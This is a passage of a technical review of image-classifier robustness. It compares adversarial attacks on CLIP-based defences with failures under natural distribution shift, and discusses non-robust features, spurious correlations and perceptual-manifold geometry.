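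CLIPure shows what can happen when a later test removes an unintended obstacle to the attack. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) used no adversarial training and originally reported 76.3% accuracy on ImageNet without an attack and 72.6% under attack at 4/255, well above ΔCLIP's 60.0%. One version, CLIPure-Cos, repeatedly moves an image's embedding towards that of the unfinished caption "a photo of a." before classifying it. Another, CLIPure-Diff, uses a diffusion model to make the embedding more typical of ordinary images.

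Zhang and colleagues now explain in an appendix that a software setting had kept the attack's gradients from passing through these steps. This left the attacks without a usable gradient, so they failed. The following figures are for CIFAR-10, except those in the last column, which are for an unspecified test set.

| Version | Originally reported, 8/255 | Square Attack, 8/255 | Attack with approximate gradients |
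|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPure-Cos | 91.1% | 3.3% | – |
| CLIPure-Diff | 88.0% | 74.6% | 0.1% |

Square Attack, which needs no gradients, was enough to defeat CLIPure-Cos. CLIPure-Diff withstood it on most images but failed against BPDA, an attack that uses a simple approximation in place of a step it can't differentiate. The abstract still gives the original figures, and the appendix still calls CLIPure-Diff highly robust, which is true at most against attackers who can't access the model's gradients.

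The appendix also explains why CLIPure-Cos kept CLIP's ordinary accuracy. Its steps were so large that the embedding swung back and forth, and after an even number of steps it pointed in nearly its original direction. The procedure therefore hardly changed the classifier's predictions, even though it hid the gradients.

*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) still describes CLIP as vulnerable to adversarial perturbations and lists several newer defences, some of which adjust the text prompt for each image. Until a defence of this kind has been tested by attackers who know how it works, its robust accuracy is weak evidence that one model has both kinds of robustness.

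### What a single model can refute

ΔCLIP exceeds the frontier drawn from ImageNet networks, so that frontier is not a limit on all classifiers. It is more accurate than the standard Swin-B on all four natural-shift sets in the first table, and its robust accuracy at 4/255 is 60.0%, compared with 57.3% for the adversarially trained Swin-B. The attacks and test samples differed slightly, but no ImageNet model in that benchmark comes close to matching ΔCLIP on both kinds of robustness. Any proof that classifiers cannot be this robust to both shift and attack would have to assume something that is not true of ΔCLIP.

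More data can raise every score at once, so adversarial training may still involve a tradeoff when data and compute are fixed. The following accuracies under shift are invented.

| Training data | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 35% | 28% |
| Web images | 75% | 60% |

The adversarially trained web model is far better than the standard ImageNet model, but adversarial training lowers accuracy in both rows, and by more points in the second.

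Two results suggest that adversarial robustness still comes with some loss of accuracy at web scale, although both concern images without a deliberate shift. First, in the failed attack on CLIPure, a CLIPA model (a variant of CLIP with an image encoder of the same nominal size as ΔCLIP's) labelled 79.3% of 1,000 ImageNet images correctly. Its accuracy without an attack must have been at least about as high, whereas ΔCLIP's is 74.8%. This is only weak evidence, because the two models' training data may have differed.

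The second comes from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images using CLIP's image encoder. Wang and colleagues built versions of it on ΔCLIP with and without further adversarial training. On a standard set of questions, the further training at 8/255 raised accuracy under attacks of that size from 41.1% to 52.4%, but lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 74.8% to 69.5%. The version with further training also used a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, which may account for part of the loss.

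A decisive experiment would train ΔCLIP's architecture on the same images and captions with and without attacks, then compare the two models on natural shifts. It would need two standard models, one that processes as many images as ΔCLIP, to isolate the effect of the attacks, and one that uses as much compute. Each PGD step takes roughly one additional forward and backward pass through the image encoder, so a standard model could process about three times as many images with the compute that adversarial training uses at two steps per image. The adversarially trained model might match the first standard model on shifted images but do worse than the second.

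## Whether the two failures share a cause

Failure under adversarial attack and failure under distribution shift probably have overlapping causes, but none of the proposed explanations fully covers both. One explanation is that both occur because classifiers use features that predict the label but mean nothing to people. A rival explanation is that attacks succeed because of the geometry of high-dimensional decision regions, while shifts cause errors because the training data do not determine which features a classifier should use. The two explanations imply different effects on one failure when a training method reduces the other.

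### Predictive features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that standard training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to see. An attacker can change the network's answer by changing those patterns.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two labels, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, its usefulness without and with an attack is

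$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[y f(x)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right]$$

where $D$ is the distribution of the training images. A useful feature is robust if it still predicts the label under attack, and non-robust if the attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. In the following invented example, the attacker can change each of two features by 0.2 before scaling.

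| Feature | Average for the two labels | Standard deviation within a label | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack | Accuracy alone | Accuracy alone under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 1 and −1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 84% | 79% |
| Faint pattern | 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.89 | −0.89 | 98% | 2% |

Without an attack, the faint pattern predicts the class better than the outline does. If the two features have independent Gaussian noise, the most accurate linear classifier gives the pattern 40 times the weight of the outline. That classifier is 98.7% accurate on unmodified images and about 8% accurate under attack.

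To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran a relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones:

1. They trained a standard network on the original images.
2. For each training image they chose a target class, then altered the image slightly so that the network assigned it to that class.
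3. They replaced the image's label with the target class. To a person, the image looked unchanged and the new label looked wrong.
4. They trained a new network on the relabelled images and tested it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
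| Relabelled, same target for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

When the targets are random, the visible content of a training image gives almost no information about its new label. The attack may still create a weak correlation between robust features and the target, and Ilyas and colleagues cite an estimate that a network can gain a small amount of test accuracy from this correlation.

Fixed targets rule out this explanation. If every dog has the label "cat", a network that relies on visible shape learns to call dogs cats and gets nearly every test image wrong. An accuracy of 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, therefore means the invisible features outweighed the visible ones on many test images.

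Another experiment removed the non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, the researchers started from an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically in its last hidden layer. Standard training on the altered images produced a network with good accuracy both with and without an attack. When the researchers matched the representations of a standard network instead, the new network had almost no robustness. Adversarial vulnerability therefore depends on the features available in the training data as well as on the training method.

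The accuracies in the table were measured on test images from the original source, so they do not show whether the invisible features still predict the label after a shift. That depends on $\mathbb{E}_{D'}[y f(x)]$, where $D'$ is the distribution of the shifted images. A feature can fail under distribution shift but not under attack, or the reverse, as these hypothetical cases illustrate.

| | Small attacks cannot reverse it | Small attacks can reverse it |
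|---|---|---|
| **Still predicts the label after the shift** | Outline of the bird | Fine feather texture |
| **Stops predicting the label** | Lake behind the bird | Faint pattern left by one camera |

If the two failures had the same cause, most features would belong in the top left or bottom right cell. Adversarial training discourages the use of non-robust features, so it would then generally improve accuracy under shift. In Liu and colleagues' model pairs, L-infinity adversarial training raised accuracy on stylised images but lowered it on ObjectNet, partly because ordinary accuracy fell. Non-robust features may therefore contribute to failures when image style changes, but probably contribute less when backgrounds and viewpoints change.

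Non-robust features do not explain every successful attack either. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit such features, and from which a network cannot learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in a particular network's weights. Unlike many adversarial examples, Nakkiran's did not transfer to other networks. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images, the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images. This fits their view that different networks learn similar non-robust features. A blind spot in one network's weights has no obvious connection to distribution shift, because images from new conditions would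 reach it only by chance.

### Adversarial vulnerability as reliance on spurious correlations

Causal accounts make the stronger claim that attackers exploit spurious correlations. *CausalAdv* (2021) attributes adversarial vulnerability to excessive reliance on correlations between the label and "style" variables, which don't determine it. A network that learns such a correlation does well on ordinary test images, where the correlation holds, but an attacker can break it. On this view, an attack is a special case of distribution shift. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, similarly describe adversarial examples as perhaps the most extreme form of networks' brittleness under shift.

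But "spurious" can refer to quite different features. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) hypothesises that backgrounds, colours and camera angles may make a network vulnerable. However, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 cannot turn the lake behind a bird into a meadow, and *CausalAdv* concedes that drastic changes of style hardly occur within the usual budgets. At most, the attacker can make the network respond as if the lake had become a meadow. Experiments, not a causal diagram, would have to show whether that is easier than making the network respond as if the bird had changed.

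Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to local patterns that are generally imperceptible. Their training method presents each image from several simulated points of gaze and favours features that respond linearly to interpolation between them. Their explanation is close to that of Ilyas and colleagues and avoids the difficulty about large backgrounds. It also weakens the connection to distribution shift, because a network could stop using imperceptible patterns and still classify every bird on a lake as a waterbird.

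The colour-cue experiment of Moayeri and colleagues is a counterexample to the general claim that spurious features increase vulnerability, because some of them, such as a tint too strong for the attacker to remove, raise robust accuracy. Most spurious features could still increase vulnerability. If they do, group DRO or last-layer retraining should usually make a Waterbirds classifier harder to attack. Finding no improvement at attack budgets small enough to avoid the floor effect would count against this weaker claim, but nobody seems to have made this comparison yet.

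CLIP is highly robust to natural shift but hardly at all to L-infinity attacks, so a large gain in robustness to natural shift need not bring much robustness to attack. This is indirect evidence against a shared cause. It is stronger evidence against explanations based on backgrounds than against Tang and colleagues' explanation, because CLIP may still depend on imperceptible spurious patterns that natural shifts leave intact.

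### Relabelling images that have a spurious feature

Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, repeated the relabelling experiment on data with a known spurious feature. Besides ordinary attacks, they used plausible counterfactuals, which are images altered just enough to change a classifier's answer while still resembling the images of the new class. For an image $x$ and target class $t$, they look for the image $x'$ that minimises

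$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + \gamma L(x', t) - \tau\,\hat{q}(x', t) + \beta\|x'-x\|_0$$

The loss $L$ is small when the classifier predicts $t$. $\hat{q}$ estimates how typical $x'$ is of that class, and an ordinary attack has no such term for plausibility. The last term counts the altered values. The constants $\gamma$, $\tau$ and $\beta$ set the importance of each aim.

The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on each set of altered and relabelled Waterbirds images, then tested it on unmodified images with correct labels.

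| Training images | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, correct labels | 87.6% | 65.0% |
| L2 attack, relabelled | 86.1% | 56.6% |
| L-infinity attack, relabelled | 86.0% | 61.7% |
| Plausible counterfactuals, relabelled | 86.5% | 76.1% |

The networks trained on attacked images provide especially useful evidence about a shared cause. Their worst-group accuracy was 57% and 62%. It would have been near zero if the perturbations carried information only about backgrounds, so they apparently carried information about the birds as well. But worst-group accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower than after standard training, while average accuracy was less than two points lower. The features that attacks exploit therefore probably include background features, perhaps in a larger proportion than the features that standard training uses. On SpuCoAnimals, where large dogs are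 mostly outdoors and small dogs indoors, worst-group accuracy was also lower, at 56.1% and 57.5% compared with 65.6%, although average accuracy fell by four or five points too.

Plausible counterfactuals raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 11 points over standard training. Sadiku and colleagues, who give the gain as 12%, attribute it to plausibility because it directs the changes towards meaningful features. However, their counterfactuals also differ from the attacks in altering as few pixel values as possible, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these two properties. Group DRO reached much higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but it requires a background label for each training image.

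Sadiku and colleagues define the target as an incorrect label but also say they chose it at random, so it is unclear how they relabelled the images. With only two classes, an incorrect label is always the other one, so every label would have been swapped. If they instead chose between both labels at random, about half of the images kept their correct labels. In either case, the visible shapes of the birds could not have taught the network the correct labels.

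The main results do not include accuracy under attack. If reliance on spurious features were the common cause, the network with a worst-group accuracy of 76.1% should also be more robust to attack than the one with 65.0%. This would be easy to test by attacking both networks at several small perturbation budgets. If the first network were no more robust, that would count against the causal accounts.

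### Exponential misalignment

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (March 2026) give a geometric explanation that does not depend on particular features. They study a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard network, nearly all of these images look like random noise to a person.

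To sample the set, they start from random pixel values, change them step by step to raise the network's confidence in the class, and stop when it passes the threshold. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples in direction $j$ (an eigenvalue of their covariance matrix). If the samples vary equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 100. If almost all the variation is in one direction, $d$ is close to 1.

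| Model | Pixel values in an image | Participation ratio, network's set | Participation ratio, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The confidence threshold for ImageNet was 80%. For CLIP, the threshold was a similarity of 0.6 between image and caption, about twice the value for typical photographs. A meaningless string of letters had about as high a participation ratio as "a photo of a bedroom". Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently accepts exponentially more images than a person would.

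They argue that a set which extends in nearly every direction must pass close to every image, so a small change is enough to enter it. Their simplified model treats the set as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in $D$-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid includes the term $(D-d)/6$, which shrinks as $d$ grows. In their simulation for CIFAR-10, the expected squared distance is about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 50 for a full-dimensional one. Even the smaller figure corresponds to an L2 distance of about 7, four times the longest change that an L-infinity attack at 8/255 can make. The model therefore predicts that higher-dimensional sets lie closer to images, but it does not explain why such small attacks succeed.

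The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to over 70% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, and their high-confidence sets were farther from random images. ImageNet networks showed the same trend. For a CIFAR-10 network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples looked like horses, dogs or deer, and these came from classes with participation ratios between 80 and 140.

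Part of this correlation may be due to the sampling method. Random noise varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is close to the maximum. If a network is easy to fool, a slight change to the noise is enough to reach the threshold, so the samples keep nearly the same ratio. A robust network requires larger changes, which can reduce the ratio. The measured variances fit this explanation, since those for standard networks cluster around 0.1, close to the variance of uniform noise between 0 and 1, which is about 0.08. A high participation ratio may therefore be partly a result of a network being easy to fool, rather than an explanation for it.

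Training a network specifically to have a lower participation ratio would be a better test, but none of the 18 networks was trained this way. If robust accuracy did not rise, that would count against the explanation. So would a highly robust network with a ratio near the maximum. One network provides partial evidence of this kind, with a robust accuracy of 43.2% and participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. It is far from fully robust, but it resists many attacks with little reduction in the ratio for some classes.

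Salvatore and colleagues also argue that non-robust features alone would not explain why robust networks have lower participation ratios. But the two explanations are compatible. A network that responds to thousands of faint patterns can become confident after small changes in many directions. Ilyas and colleagues' theory is also partly geometric. In their model with Gaussian data, vulnerability arises when a change that is small in L2 norm is large in terms of the features that separate the classes.

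The participation ratio does not seem to determine robustness to natural shift. CLIP's ratio is about as high as the standard ResNet-50's, although CLIP models are far more accurate on new photographs and drawings. The comparison is rough because the thresholds differ, but it suggests that attacks and natural shifts have separate causes. Attacks and errors under random noise do share a cause, because the distance to the decision boundary affects both.

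### What the training data leave undetermined

Natural shift can cause failures without an attacker or a nearby decision boundary. If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, a classifier can fit the data perfectly by using the bird, the background or both. More images of the same kind would not help determine which is right, because the resulting classifiers give different answers only when a bird appears on the other background.

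Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested how few training images it takes for a network to learn a spurious correlation. They added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or a field of random pixel values, to a few training images of one class. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1.

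With the strongest random pattern, altering one to three images in a training set of at least 50,000 was enough to increase this count significantly. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, staying between 87.6% and 89.3% in all the CIFAR-10 experiments. Accuracy on test images with the pattern began to fall further once about 10 to 100 training images contained it. The effect also occurred with natural contexts, such as autumn scenes. Ten training images that linked a context to one class significantly changed the predictions for other classes in five of nine trials.

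These results fit the idea that classifiers fail under distribution shift because the training data don't determine how to handle some cases. The pattern never appeared with another class during training, so the data contained no evidence about how to classify images that combine the two.

Shah and colleagues found that their networks ignored fully predictive features in favour of a simpler, less accurate one. Gaps in the training data therefore don't fully explain why networks use unreliable features, since these networks did so even though the data favoured better ones. The preference for simple features may be a shared cause of the two failures, because it can also leave the decision boundary close to the images.

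Yang and colleagues suggest that rare spurious correlations might cause some adversarial examples, but they did not test this. Someone who knows the planted pattern can use it to fool the network, though the pattern is usually too large to count as an ordinary attack. Even their faintest random pattern changes some pixel values by up to 0.25, about eight times the usual L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10. Researchers could test the hypothesis by computing small attacks on networks trained with and without the planted images, then checking whether training on those images makes the attacks more similar to the pattern.

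Yang and colleagues also cite Weng and colleagues (2020), who found that making a network more robust to adversarial examples made it more vulnerable to backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a pattern in the training data. Yang and colleagues infer that rare spurious correlations cannot be the only cause of adversarial examples.

Adding Gaussian noise to the training images helped with both problems. It weakened the response to the planted pattern in Yang and colleagues' experiments, and it moved the decision boundary farther from the images in Ford and colleagues' experiments. But noise could do this in two separate ways, by obscuring a pattern that appears in only a few images and by penalising errors close to every image. Its success therefore does not establish that the two failures share a cause.
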